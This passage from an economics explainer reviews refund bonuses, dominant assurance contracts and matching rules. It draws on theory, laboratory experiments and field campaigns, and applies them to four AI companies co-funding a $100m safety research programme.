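In every equilibrium with a pool of $40m or less, the pledges reach the target and the sponsor pays no bonus. The bonus can still change what people do, even though nobody receives it. Tabarrok compares it to deposit insurance, using Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's 1983 model of bank runs.

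A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. If depositors expect a run, they rush to withdraw before the money is gone, and the run happens. If the government promises to repay depositors in full, a depositor who expects a run has no reason to join it, so the run never starts and the government pays nothing.

The refund bonus affects expectations in a similar way. If every company expects the target to be missed, each pledges in order to collect the bonus. Those pledges bring the total close enough to the target that a company that would rather have the research can make up the difference, so the expectation of failure turns out to be wrong.

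Unlike deposit insurance, which only restores what depositors already had, a refund bonus leaves pledgers better off than if they had never pledged. If the bonus were too large, companies could want a pledge to fail, whereas depositors have no reason to want a bank run.

The companies also have to believe the sponsor would pay the bonus. Tabarrok assumes the contract is enforceable, and compares the entrepreneur to a lottery, which must pay prizes after selling the tickets. A sponsor could make the promise more credible by depositing the bonus pool with a third party in advance.

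### What survives when values are private

Zubrickas's result holds only when there is no uncertainty about the group's total value. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) proves that when each person knows only their own value, a suitable bonus eliminates every equilibrium in which the project has no chance of success.

For a proportional bonus, the reason is the same as when everyone knows the values. If failure were certain, somebody could pledge slightly more and collect a larger bonus. Cason and colleagues prove the same result for a fixed bonus that the sponsor pays to anyone who pledges at least an equal share of the cost. That version suits the four companies less well, because an equal share is more than the programme is worth to D.

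This guarantee is weak, because an equilibrium with a 5% chance of success would satisfy it. Cason and colleagues note that campaigns can still fail even when the project is worth its cost, because people don't know which of several equilibria the others have in mind. If A and B each expect the other to value the programme highly, both may pledge too little. The theory supports the claim that bonuses prevent total collapse more firmly than the claim that they bring success. It also suggests that failed campaigns should come closer to the target when there is a bonus.

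### Why pledgers wait

So far the companies have all pledged at once, but on a crowdfunding site people pledge over weeks and can see the running total. Chandra and colleagues show that if a bonus ignores timing, nobody has a reason to pledge before the deadline while everyone else is waiting. D loses nothing by holding back until the last day. A, B and C might have covered the cost by then, and if they haven't, D can still pledge and qualify for the bonus. But if all four companies wait, they have to coordinate $100m of pledges in the final minutes. Damle, Moti and colleagues (2018) call this a race condition in *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding*.

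One solution is to pay the bonus only on early pledges. Cason and colleagues prove that this also removes the equilibria in which failure is certain. It lowers the sponsor's maximum payout as well. In theory, early pledges shouldn't matter in an ordinary all-or-nothing campaign. An early pledge brings the total closer to the target, but the person who made it has less to gain from adding more, and the two effects cancel out. Cason and colleagues think early pledges matter in practice because people take them as a sign of cooperation and suspect free riding when a campaign starts slowly.

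Computer scientists have designed bonuses that shrink over time. In Chandra and colleagues' version, each pledger receives securities that pay a fixed amount if the project fails. The price of a security rises as people buy more of them, so the same pledge earns a larger bonus if it comes early. Damle and colleagues consider this too hard to explain to ordinary contributors and too expensive to run as a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement on a blockchain. They find that a project can reach its target without a last-minute rush if the bonus is larger for bigger pledges and smaller for later ones.

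Their cheapest scheme gives pledgers extra credit for coming early. For example, the sponsor might credit the first company with an extra $10m, the second with $5m, and keep halving the credit for each later company. Each company's share of the bonus pool is its pledge plus its credit, divided by total pledges plus $20m. The credits can never add up to more than $20m, so the sponsor can't overspend. Suppose A has pledged $36m, the total is stuck at $86m, and the pool is $10m. A would receive about $4.3m if it had pledged first and about $3.6m if it had pledged third, a small difference next to its $36m pledge. A sponsor dealing with four companies could more simply keep them from waiting for each other by collecting sealed pledges and opening them together.

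### Other versions

*Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (Chandra, Gujar and Narahari, 2016) adds a bonus for bringing in other contributors, which the sponsor again pays only if the project fails. This helps a crowdfunded project reach people who would value it but haven't heard of it, a problem that doesn't arise when the funders are four well-known companies.

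*Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (Damle, Moti and colleagues, 2019) allows for people whom the project would harm, such as the neighbours of a planned garbage dump. It sets two funding targets, one for the project and one against it, and whichever is reached first decides whether the project goes ahead. An AI company could be in the neighbours' position if it expected the research to expose flaws in its own models. The paper also proposes an extra reward, based on reported confidence, for people who are so sure the project will succeed that they see no need to pay.

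A bonus can also signal a project's quality. In *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024), entrepreneurs know whether their projects are good, while investors have only unreliable hints. Bad projects are more likely to miss their funding targets, so promising a bonus costs their owners more. In equilibrium, entrepreneurs with good projects always offer a bonus and those with bad projects only sometimes do, so investors trust projects with a bonus more. The bonus has to be smaller than the return on a good project, or people would invest just to collect it. For a research programme, the signal would depend on the sponsor knowing more about the research than the companies do and risking its own money on the bonus. Neither is certain when the companies employ many of the leading experts.

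## Do refund bonuses work in laboratory experiments?

Refund bonuses usually work in laboratory experiments, but how well depends on the size of the bonus and the value of the project. The theory predicts that a bonus will keep a campaign from collapsing, but not that the campaign will always reach its target. Tabarrok summed up the experimental results on Marginal Revolution in August 2026 as "they work!" Most of these experiments come from the people who designed the bonuses. Tabarrok and Zubrickas ran their main studies with Cason at Purdue University, using Purdue students.

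### Raising 300 in two minutes

In a 2021 experiment, Cason and colleagues put students in groups of ten and gave each group two projects to fund in every round. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars. Each student was privately told how much each project was worth to them, a random amount between 20 and 100. On average, a project was worth 600 to the whole group, twice its cost.

The group then had two minutes to make pledges. Students could pledge as often as they liked but couldn't take a pledge back, and everyone could see the pledges and the running total. If the total reached 300, all ten students received their own value for the project, including any who had paid nothing, and money above 300 was lost. If the total fell short, students got their pledges back.

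Some projects offered only this refund. Others added a bonus of 20% of the student's pledge, either on all pledges or only on those made in the first minute.

| | No bonus | 20% on all pledges | 20% on first-minute pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | 170 | 220 | 230 |
| Reached the target | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall in failed campaigns | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Students who pledged nothing in failed campaigns | 22% | 8% | 8% |
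| Average total after one minute | 164 | 165 | 234 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate significantly, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The shortfalls fit the theory well. Campaigns that failed without a bonus tended to fall far short, with more than two students in ten giving nothing, while those that failed with a bonus fell short by much less. Earnings were also more equal when the bonus covered all pledges, as the theory predicts.

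The two projects in a round always had different bonus rules, so every project without a bonus was paired with one that offered a bonus. Students were 35 percentage points more likely to make their first pledge to a project with the early bonus than to one without, so some of the gap in success rates could come from money that moved between projects. Cason and colleagues found that the other project's rules typically made no significant difference, but they never ran two projects without bonuses side by side. An ordinary all-or-nothing pledge might succeed more than 43.5% of the time by itself.

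### Waiting for the last ten seconds

Without a bonus, if the other students pledged little in the first minute, a student was significantly less likely to pledge in the second, and the campaign usually failed. This fits Cason and colleagues' view that people take early pledges as a sign of cooperation.

A bonus on all pledges prevented most of these collapses but encouraged delay. Cason and colleagues recorded when each campaign first had a pivotal student, someone who would gain by paying the whole remaining amount alone. This happened in 65% of campaigns without a bonus and 94% of campaigns with a bonus on all pledges. But with that bonus it typically happened after 110 of the 120 seconds, which left very little time to settle who would pay the rest. With the early bonus, it happened in 89% of campaigns, typically after 58 seconds. In all three versions, having a pivotal student ten seconds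 sooner was associated with a success rate about 8% higher.

Students kept pledging in the second minute even though those pledges no longer earned the early bonus. They had seen others cooperating, and the reason didn't seem to matter to them.

The groups' success rate fell by almost one percentage point per round under all the rules, because students increasingly held their money back until the final seconds.

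### Do the bonuses pay for themselves?

The early bonus cost an average of 12.8 experimental dollars per campaign, including successful campaigns, and the bonus on all pledges cost 21.4. Cason and colleagues asked whether a sponsor could recover this expense through the extra successes by setting the target above the project's cost. Keeping the target at 300, they assumed that the project cost 273 or 250 and that the sponsor kept the difference.

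| Sponsor's average takings per campaign | No bonus | 20% on all pledges | 20% on first-minute pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project costs 273 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 |
| Project costs 250 | 25.4 | 17.0 | 31.8 |

Only the early bonus earned the sponsor more than offering no bonus. Its lead of 1.0 in the first row is smaller than the margin of error, and even its lead of 6.4 in the second row could be chance. The early bonus probably came close to paying for itself, but the bonus on all pledges did not.

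A foundation or government would probably not add a markup, so it would bear the cost of the bonuses. Dividing the average bonus by the rise in the success rate gives the cost of one extra successful campaign, which is about 54 (18% of the target) for the early bonus and about 126 (42%) for the bonus on all pledges. If the same ratio held for the $100m research programme, a sponsor would spend about $18m on early bonuses for each extra programme that went ahead, much less than the research itself would cost.

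### Bonus size, group size and competing projects

In Tabarrok's simplest model, any bonus that covers the cost of signing is enough. The students needed more than that. Cason and colleagues tried five other bonuses with four groups each:

| Bonus | Campaigns that reached the target |
|---|---|
| 10% on first-minute pledges | 49% |
| 3 for anyone who pledges at least 30 | 50% |
| 6 for anyone who pledges at least 30 | 63% |
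| 6 for the first five people to pledge at least 30 | 48% |
| 6 for the first five people to pledge at least 50 | 56% |

All five bonus schemes had success rates above the 43.5% baseline, but the increase was significant for only two: a bonus of 6 for anyone who pledged at least 30, and a bonus of 6 for the first five people to pledge at least 50. Halving the bonus from 20% to 10% removed most of the benefit. Under all five schemes, failed campaigns missed the target by an average of 35 to 58, instead of 86.

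Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, ran an earlier experiment in which students had no running total to watch. They studied bonus size, group size and what people knew about each other's values. People responded to bonuses in the direction the theory predicts, but with systematic errors. The errors fit a model in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. Li, Liu and Swallow (2021), in *Assurance Contracts to Support Multi-Unit Threshold Public Goods in Environmental Markets*, judge that the 2017 results do not strongly support the claim that bonuses generally beat ordinary refunds.

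In a 2019 study, Cason and Zubrickas added the two-minute clock and varied the number of projects competing for money. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the 2019 and 2021 studies, bonuses helped most when two projects were available and only early pledges qualified. Of the 280 students in the 2021 data, 80 came from the 2019 sessions.

### When some projects are bad

Every project in the 2021 experiment was worth more than it cost, so the experiment could not show whether bonuses also draw money into projects worth less than they cost. The signalling experiment, which Cason and colleagues published in *Management Science* in 2025, included such projects.

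Cason and colleagues recruited 168 students and put them in groups of two entrepreneurs and two investors. Each entrepreneur had one project, which was good 43% of the time. An investor could put $1 into each project or keep it for a safe return of $1.50. A project went ahead only if both investors chose it. Each investor then earned a return of $3 if the project was good and lost the dollar if it was bad. When a project was bad, each investor had only a one-in-four chance of receiving a warning.

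If only one investor chose a project, that investor got the dollar back, plus another $1 from the entrepreneur if the project carried a bonus. After 20 rounds without bonuses, the students played 40 with them. In some sessions entrepreneurs, who knew the quality of their project, decided whether to offer a bonus. In others the computer assigned bonuses at random, so a bonus was worth the same money but carried no information about quality.

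| Share of projects funded | Entrepreneur chose the bonus | Computer assigned the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects, with a bonus | 62% | 29% |
| Good projects, without a bonus | 8% | 7% |
| Bad projects, with a bonus | 31% | 21% |
| Bad projects, without a bonus | 4% | 6% |
| All good projects | 46% | 18% |
| All bad projects | 13% | 14% |

Entrepreneurs offered a bonus on 70% of good projects and 31% of bad ones. Investors were right to treat the bonus as a sign of quality. They averaged $2.86 when they backed a project whose owner had chosen to offer one, compared with $2.50 for the safe option (both figures include the original dollar). When the computer assigned the bonus, investors still backed those projects 59% of the time but averaged only $1.99.

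Entrepreneurs with good projects earned $2.39 on average when they offered a refund bonus and $1.65 when they didn't, yet they didn't offer one 30% of the time.

The random bonuses raised the funding rate of bad projects from 6% to 21%, because people liked the bonus itself. A foundation that offered a bonus for a research programme without knowing whether the research was good could get a worthless programme funded.

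### Owners who hold out

The holdout experiment, which Tabarrok described on Marginal Revolution and the *Journal of Urban Economics* published in 2026, is closer to company D's position. In each round, the owners decided whether to sell to a buyer who needed several of them to agree, and an owner who refused could earn more than those who sold. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma because the group needs some members to do something that each would rather leave to the others.

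In the second half of the sessions, owners who could earn a refund bonus sold 35% more often than owners who couldn't, and their groups reached the required number of sales nearly twice as often. A modest increase in individual sales can have this larger effect on groups because several people have to agree at once. For example, if two owners each accept half the time and then each start accepting 35% more often, the chance that both accept rises from 25% to about 46%.

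So a bonus can bring in more participants even when staying out is more profitable. But these figures come from people who had already played half a session, and the four companies wouldn't get that practice.

### Tests by other researchers

Economists outside the Purdue team have tested a different kind of refund bonus, which they call an assurance payment. Li, Liu and Swallow asked groups of five to seven students to fund up to six units of a public good, such as successive fields of bird habitat. Each unit cost 10 per member. The first was worth about 20 to each member and the last about 10. Students pledged without seeing each other's choices. A student who pledged at least a set amount, for example 14, received a bonus of that amount if the unit was the first to miss its target. This bonus was much larger than Purdue's 20%.

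| Unit | Value divided by cost | Funded without a bonus | Highest rate under any bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 53% | 77% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 13% | 45% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1% | 13% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0% | 5% |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

The last column overstates how well the bonuses worked, since it takes the best of five designs for each unit. A bonus of 14 did best on every unit up to the fifth. A bonus of 10 made no significant difference on the first two units, where it gave students a reason to pledge 10 when many could afford more. Li and colleagues think the bonus works largely because people use it as a guide to how much to pledge. With a bonus of 14, 35% of all pledges were exactly 14.

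When only the first three units carried a bonus of 10, students pledged less towards units four to six than students who had no bonuses. As a share of what those units were worth to the group, their pledges were three to eight percentage points lower. A sponsor who put a bonus on one research programme might similarly draw some money away from others.

In *Assurance payments on the coordination of threshold public goods provision*, Li, Chen and Liu (2023) repeated the test with a single project. Bonuses again raised total pledges and the rate of success. The remaining failures came mostly from people misjudging what others would do, even where success was the only equilibrium. This fits the Purdue results, where a third of campaigns still failed under the best bonus.

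These two studies support the general idea, but neither repeats the Purdue design, and no outside team appears to have done so. In *Market Provisioning Better Public Goods*, a poster from Florida State University, Robinson and Isaac propose an experiment to compare ordinary crowdfunding, refund bonuses and a formula for matching small donations, but they report no results.

### From ten students to four companies

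The four companies' programme is worth 1.4 times its cost, which makes it a harder case than any project in the 2021 experiment, where even the least valuable was worth almost 1.6 times its cost. In one statistical analysis of that experiment, a project worth 100 more to the group was about 30 percentage points more likely to reach its target, while the early bonus added 19 points. Li and colleagues tested a unit worth 1.4 times its cost, and the best bonus raised its success rate only from 1% to 13%. That understates what a bonus could do for a single programme, because this was the fourth unit, and a group could fund it only after funding the first three.

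The low ratio also makes the same bonus riskier. The largest possible payout in the laboratory was 60, a fifth of the 300 the group stood to gain from an average project. A 20% bonus on $100m of pledges would be $20m, half of the $40m the companies stand to gain.

The experimenters also told each student exactly what a project was worth to them. An AI company would have to estimate the value of research that might prevent a disaster, and it might lower its estimate after seeing a rival pledge very little. Cason and colleagues list this kind of shared uncertainty as a subject for future experiments.

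The stakes were tiny. Fifty experimental dollars were worth one US dollar, so a whole project cost $6 and the bonus on a typical pledge came to about 12 cents. It is unclear whether bonuses would work better or worse with companies. A company with lawyers and a finance department might understand the bonus better than a student with two minutes to decide, or its managers might ignore the bonus because it is small next to their budget.

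The most doubtful assumption is that the target is binding. In the laboratory, a total of 299 bought nothing because nobody could add the missing dollar, but a research sponsor could cover a shortfall. Suppose the target is $100m, the sponsor has promised a 20% bonus if pledges fall short, and companies pledge only $95m. If the sponsor declares failure, it owes $19m in bonuses and gets no research. If it adds $5m, the programme goes ahead. Covering the shortfall is cheaper than paying the bonuses whenever pledges exceed about $83m. The companies can work this out too, so they would have little reason to pledge the last $17m.

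## What do real fundraising campaigns show about thresholds?

In laboratory experiments, software returns the money when a group misses its target, but a real fundraiser has to promise refunds, and donors have to believe the promise and think it matters. In late 1999 the University of Central Florida wrote to 3,000 households and offered refunds to only some of them. The economists List and Lucking-Reiley, who ran the campaign as an experiment and reported it in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002), knew of no earlier test of refunds in a real charity appeal.

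### Seed money and refunds in Florida

The university was setting up a centre for environmental policy and needed computers that cost $3,000 each. List and Lucking-Reiley chose households with incomes above $70,000 that had given to charity before, and divided them at random into six groups of 500, each with its own computer to fund.

Some letters said that the university already had 10% of the price, and others said 33% or 67%. Fundraisers call this seed money, meaning money a campaign has before it asks the public. Half of the letters promised a refund if the group fell short, and the other half said that the centre would then spend the gifts on its running costs.

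| Seed money | Left to raise | Given without a refund offer | Given with a refund offer | Households that gave | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 (10%) | $2,700 | $202 | $379 | 3.7% | $15 |
| $1,000 (33%) | $2,000 | $805 | $863 | 6.4% | $26 |
| $2,000 (67%) | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 | 8.2% | $40 |

Seed money had a far larger effect than refunds. With the most seed money, more than twice as many households gave, and their average gift was more than twice as large. Refunds raised total giving by 21% by increasing the size of gifts, not the number of donors. Refunds never determined whether the university could buy a computer, since both groups with 67% seed money passed their targets and the other four fell far short.

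Offering refunds also left the university with less money. It returned $1,242 to donors in the two refund groups that missed their targets, so it kept $1,775 from the refund groups and $2,492 from the groups without refunds. A charity that can use a partial sum loses by promising refunds unless it expects to reach its target. A research fund that could make good use of a partial sum such as $60m would face the same trade-off.

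List and Lucking-Reiley were testing a theory that the economist James Andreoni published in 1998. He argued that seed money works by removing the equilibrium in which nobody gives. In the example of the four companies and the $100m programme, a sponsor could do this by putting in slightly more than $50m. Company A values the programme at $50m, so it would then pay the rest alone if nobody else pledged. (The other three could still leave the whole remaining bill to A.)

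The Florida results don't fit this explanation well. A refund promise should already ease donors' fear that others won't give, so seed money should have mattered little to households that had one, but it mattered about as much to them as to everyone else. List and Lucking-Reiley suggest that donors may instead have taken a large amount of seed money as a sign that the centre was worth supporting, or as a hint about how much to give. Companies that can judge a research programme for themselves would learn less from either signal.

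Between the lowest and highest levels of seed money, the university's share rose by $1,700 per computer and the average group's gifts rose by $1,339. A charity using its own money as the seed would have ended up worse off. A foundation that wanted the computers bought might be satisfied, since each extra dollar it put in would have drawn about 79 cents from other people.

The donors gave $30 each on average, and hardly any could have expected their gift to decide the outcome. Even so, 37 people gave to the two groups with the least seed money, which raised 7% and 14% of what they needed. Some of them probably gave because they liked supporting the centre, whether or not it got the computer. Each of the four companies would pay a large share of the total, so the threshold should influence them more than it did the households. Goodwill would probably influence the companies less.

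### Wind turbines on the electricity bill

Renewable energy is more like shared safety research than a university computer is, because households that pay nothing breathe the same cleaner air as those that pay. Niagara Mohawk made an unusually large attempt to fund it through a provision point, letting customers add a fee to their electricity bills. According to Rose, Clark and colleagues (1999), in *The Private Provision of Public Goods*, the company set a target of $864,000, or about 12,000 customers paying $6 a month for a year. The money would have paid for a renewable plant serving 1,200 homes and for planting 50,000 trees.

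Niagara Mohawk got into serious financial difficulty, cancelled most of its advertising and suspended the offer before the programme had reached or missed its target. It had mentioned the programme briefly in a bill insert and sent a brochure to about 3% of its customers.

Before the programme ended, Rose and colleagues telephoned a sample of customers, described the offer and let them sign up during the call. Far more of them joined than in earlier green-power programmes that had asked for voluntary payments. The call itself may explain much of the difference, because everyone who answered heard about the offer, while earlier programmes had relied on advertising that many customers never noticed. The refund and the threshold may have contributed too, since Rose and colleagues found that features of the funding mechanism influenced who joined.

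Two smaller programmes reached their targets. In early 1994 the city-owned utility in Traverse City, Michigan, which had 9,000 customers, offered to put up a $620,000 wind turbine if 200 of them agreed to pay extra. *Development and implementation of a "green rate" utility wind power project*, a conference paper, reports that 263 homes and businesses had signed up by the middle of the year, which obliged the utility to build. The extra charge added an estimated $7.58 a month, or 23%, to the average household's bill. In Fort Collins, Colorado, the city set a series of targets for up to three turbines. By early 1997 enough customers had agreed to pay about $10 a month to fund two of them. Bagnoli and Lipman had suggested raising money in stages like this for projects that can grow.

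The Traverse City target didn't cover the cost of the turbine. At $7.58 a month each, 200 households would provide about $18,000 a year and take 34 years to reach $620,000. The utility must have been counting on other income, such as ordinary electricity sales. It used the 200 signatures mainly as proof that enough customers wanted the turbine. A sponsor could similarly use a threshold among AI companies as a condition for spending its own money.

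Rose and colleagues knew of no other green-power programmes with a provision point, so in 1999 the record was two successes and one suspension. The successes are encouraging but hard to interpret without similar towns that asked for money and set no target. Traverse City signed up about 3% of its customers, compared with about 1% for the average American utility programme in the following years. But both towns were small enough for nearly everyone to hear about a specific local project, and that alone could explain the result. Niagara Mohawk had to reach customers across more than half of New York State.

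### Most Kickstarter campaigns sell something

Crowdfunding sites have hosted far more all-or-nothing campaigns than charities and utilities have. On Kickstarter, where every campaign works this way, about 60% fail, according to *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* (2023), an essay by a programmer who later built a site for dominant assurance contracts. The essay also reports that 79% of the projects that raised more than a fifth of their goal reached it.

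Together these figures imply that about four in five failed campaigns never raise a fifth of their goal. Of every 100 campaigns, 40 succeed and 60 fail. If those 40 are 79% of the campaigns that get past a fifth of their goal, then about 51 get that far and 11 of them fail. The other 49 failures never do. This estimate is rough because both figures are second-hand.

Successful campaigns often finish only slightly above their goals. The theory predicts this, because once the goal has been met, further pledges don't affect whether the project is funded. Another explanation is that fundraisers arrange the last pledges themselves. For example, a fundraiser who is $200 short on the last day can ask a relative to pledge it.

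Failed campaigns in the Purdue laboratory raised about 71% of the target on average even without a bonus, but the students there all knew about the projects and stood to benefit from them. Many Kickstarter campaigns that stall below 20% of their target probably offered something few people want or failed to reach the people who do. A refund bonus would not fix either problem. But a good project could also stall at 5% because each potential backer expects the others to stay away, and we can't tell from the final total which of these causes was responsible.

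Most Kickstarter backers are also buying a product, such as a board game or a gadget, and people who don't pay don't receive one. The maker has to cover a large design cost before producing anything, and with a threshold, each buyer pays only if enough others share that cost. This solves an assurance problem, but there is little free riding to overcome.

Some campaigns fund public goods, and open-source software is the clearest case. The essay cites successful campaigns for the programming tool Magit and the painting program Krita, and a failed one for the design program Akira, which raised 38% of its goal. Its author would bet that a refund bonus would have saved Akira. Three examples picked by an advocate can't establish a success rate for public goods, and Kickstarter's overall rate comes mostly from products.

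### All-or-nothing against keep-what-you-raise

Other crowdfunding sites, such as Indiegogo, have let fundraisers choose between an all-or-nothing campaign and one in which they keep whatever they raise. Differences in results between the two kinds of campaign may be due to the projects rather than the threshold, because fundraisers choose the rule that suits their project.

Suppose 100 fundraisers are making films, which are useless half-finished, and another 100 are raising money for open-ended needs, such as running an animal shelter. Whether the rule is all-or-nothing or lets them keep whatever they raise, 50 of the film-makers and 20 of the others would reach their goals. If the film-makers all choose all-or-nothing and the others all choose to keep what they raise, the success rate will be 50% under all-or-nothing and 20% under the other rule, even though the rule didn't affect whether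 anyone reached their goal.

Fundraisers also set their goals with the rule in mind. Under all-or-nothing, they have a reason to ask for less, because they lose every pledge if they miss the goal. Those who keep the money either way can set a high goal without that risk. People who doubt that their project will attract much support have the most reason to avoid all-or-nothing. Statistical analysis can adjust for the size of the goal or the type of project, but not easily for what a fundraiser privately expected. Comparisons between sites have the same weakness, because different sites attract different projects.

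The comparison also depends on what counts as success. A campaign that raises $60,000 toward a $100,000 goal and keeps the money has missed its goal, yet it has more to spend than an all-or-nothing campaign that just reached a $50,000 goal.

The Florida campaign avoids self-selection because List and Lucking-Reiley assigned the rule at random. The letters without a refund offer, which were in effect keep-what-you-raise appeals, left the university with more money than the letters with one. An all-or-nothing rule might do better for a project that is useless below its target.

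### A hayfield with a money-back bonus

Some fundraisers have gone further and promised to pay donors if the campaign fails. The most careful trial took place in Rhode Island in April and May 2014. Bobolinks nest in hayfields when farmers would like to cut the hay, so the researchers asked residents to pay a farmer to delay the harvest on ten acres. *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (Liu, Li and Swallow, 2020) describes the five offers they tested, all of which promised refunds.

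| Suggested minimum gift | Extra payment if the campaign failed |
|---|---|
| $40 | None |
| $60 | None |
| $40 | $20 |
| $40 | $40 |
| $60 | $40 |

A resident who accepted the last offer and gave $60 would get $100 back if the project fell through. People could give less than the suggested minimum, but then they didn't qualify for the extra payment.

The researchers posted 2,000 letters, about a quarter of which were undeliverable. Sixty-six people gave a total of $4,377, and 42% of it came from people who had donated to the project before. That is about 13 donors per offer, too few for firm conclusions. Neither the minimum nor the extra payment significantly changed the number of people who gave, though the estimates suggest the payment encouraged people to take part.

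The effect on gift size was mixed. The $20 payment seemed to increase gifts from new donors and reduce those from past donors, who may have taken it as a hint that a modest sum was enough. A $40 payment generally went with smaller gifts. An earlier version of the paper, *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts* (Li, Liu and Swallow, 2018), warned that a large payment or a high minimum could reduce participation or total giving. The 2020 version placed more weight on the encouraging signs and the need for a larger trial.

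Some residents found the offer strange. They were used to open-ended appeals, and nobody had ever offered to pay them if a project didn't happen. Liu and colleagues suggest presenting the payment as a thank-you from a patron who wants to encourage others to give.

### Dominant assurance contracts in public

Outside academic research, people have tried dominant assurance contracts on a very small scale. The 2023 essay lists four attempts, and two more followed.

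| What the campaign was for | Result |
|---|---|
| A donation to the Center for Election Science | Succeeded, with $300 from 20 people |
| A book review | Failed, with 9 of the 10 pledges it needed |
| A dark mode for the prediction market site Manifold | Missed its target of $2,500 in play money |
| House dinners in Berkeley, California | Failed to raise $700 |
| EnsureDone, a site for running such contracts | Succeeded, with $2,173 against a target of $629 |
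| A test of sulfur particles that reflect sunlight | Failed to raise $1,000 |

Two of the six campaigns succeeded, and together they raised less than $2,500. The contract still has no track record with large sums or with companies as donors.

The EnsureDone campaign, which the essay launched, is the most striking success, but its backers were not typical. They were readers of an online forum interested in this kind of idea, and most of the money arrived after Tabarrok recommended the campaign on his blog. People also kept giving after it reached its target, when they could no longer earn a bonus or affect whether it went ahead. Like the Florida donors, they seem to have wanted to support the project for its own sake. EnsureDone opened in November 2023 with three projects. Marginal Revolution's *World’s First Dominant Assurance Contract Platform* (2024) reports that one of them, a sulfur test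 by the company Make Sunsets, failed and that its pledgers collected their bonus.

Panickssery set a binding target when he raised money to write a book review. He asked for $20 each from ten people and promised to send back $25 each if fewer than ten paid. Nine paid. He could have kept their $180 and written the review anyway, but he stuck to his terms and lost $45. According to the essay, a public running total would have brought in a tenth pledge. A sponsor that collects sealed pledges so that companies don't wait for each other would also risk narrowly missing its target.

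Manifold built its dark mode even though the campaign for it had missed its target. After that, users would have less reason to believe that Manifold would enforce its next threshold.

### Why so few people use the contract

Tabarrok published his proposal in 1998, and 25 years later an essay found only four uses of it. The essay's explanation is that people who make public goods often don't recognise that they have a free-rider problem, so they never look for a solution.

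The risk to the fundraiser is probably a better explanation. An organiser whose ordinary crowdfunding campaign fails loses little more than time. An organiser who offers a refund bonus and overestimates demand has to pay the bonuses, and must set that money aside in advance. The organisers who most need funding are the least able to do that. The essay proposes using a prediction market, where people bet on an outcome, to estimate a campaign's chance of reaching its target before launching it. Bettors gave the dark mode a 10% chance and the dinners 45%, and both failed. They gave the book review 90%.

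Potential backers can also mistake the offer for a trick. The top comment on the Berkeley dinners called the contract a scam, and the next suggested that it must be illegal. The law is unclear. In the United States, an offer may count as a security, and so be heavily regulated, if people invest in a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether a refund bonus meets this test, and one thought the legal risk was the main reason no large crowdfunding site had adopted the idea. Payment systems are another obstacle, because they are designed to move money from customers to sellers, and a bonus moves it from sellers to customers.

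Later start-ups have moved away from public goods. HN Showcase lists Piecely, where creators can offer a bonus on encrypted work that only people who paid can open. This prevents free riding, but shared safety research can't be restricted in the same way. Spartacus.app, which received a grant from the blog Astral Codex Ten, began with high-stakes problems in which people would commit anonymously and act only if enough others did. In the blog's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, the Spartacus.app team reports moving to more everyday uses, including a dominant assurance contract for fashion pop-ups, because the high-stakes cases were too rare. It has run successful small campaigns and is still looking for a steady market.

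Some of these obstacles would matter less to AI companies, which have lawyers to check the terms and could deal with a foundation they already know. But the sponsor would risk much more, because a bonus on a failed $100m pledge could cost millions. Such deals would also be as rare as the cases Spartacus gave up on, so the sponsor could not learn the right terms from many similar campaigns.

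## When does matching bring in more money?

Assurance contracts and refund bonuses suit a project that is useless below its target. When a fund can grow one grant at a time, no company pays, because even company A gets back only 50 cents for each dollar. A matching rule can help by making each dollar a company gives buy more research.

An outside sponsor can add money to every dollar a company gives, or withhold its money until the companies reach a target. The companies can also match one another's contributions without a sponsor.

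### What a match does to the price

If a sponsor adds m dollars for each dollar a company gives, the company pays 1/(1 + m) dollars for each dollar of research. A one-to-one match cuts this price to 50 cents, and a three-to-one match cuts it to 25 cents. A company that considers only its own return will give once the price falls below what a dollar of research is worth to it.

| Company | Value to it of a dollar of research | Match it needs for each dollar | Sponsor's share of the bill |
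|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 cents | more than $1.00 | more than 50% |
| B | 40 cents | more than $1.50 | more than 60% |
| C | 30 cents | more than $2.33 | more than 70% |
| D | 20 cents | more than $4.00 | more than 80% |

Suppose a sponsor has $50m. If it gives the money to the programme directly, the companies add nothing. If it offers A slightly more than a one-to-one match, A puts in almost $50m of its own and the amount of research nearly doubles. To bring in D as well, the sponsor would have to pay more than four-fifths of the cost of whatever D funds.

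The table assumes that the companies start with no spending on research that qualifies for the match. Suppose instead that A already spends $20m on it. The match halves the price, so A might want $30m of research, which would cost A only $15m. The sponsor pays the other $15m, research grows by $10m, and A saves $5m. A's own spending would rise only if halving the price made A want more than twice as much research.

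### Companies that match one another

Suppose four identical companies each gain 40 cents from every dollar spent on shared research. None gives alone, because it would lose 60 cents on each dollar. Now suppose each has promised to add a dollar for every dollar that any other company gives. If one company gives a dollar, the other three add $3, and the $4 of research is worth $1.60 to each company. Each has paid $1, so each gains 60 cents. Matches of just over 50 cents from each of the other three would also be enough, because the companies would then fund more than $2.50 of research, which is worth more than $1 to the company that gave first.

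Guttman (1978) showed in *Understanding Collective Action* that identical, well-informed parties who match one another will voluntarily fund the best possible amount of a public good. In his model, everyone first announces a match rate and then decides how much to give. His later laboratory results, reported in *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*, supported this theory over the conventional one, in which each party takes the others' gifts as fixed.

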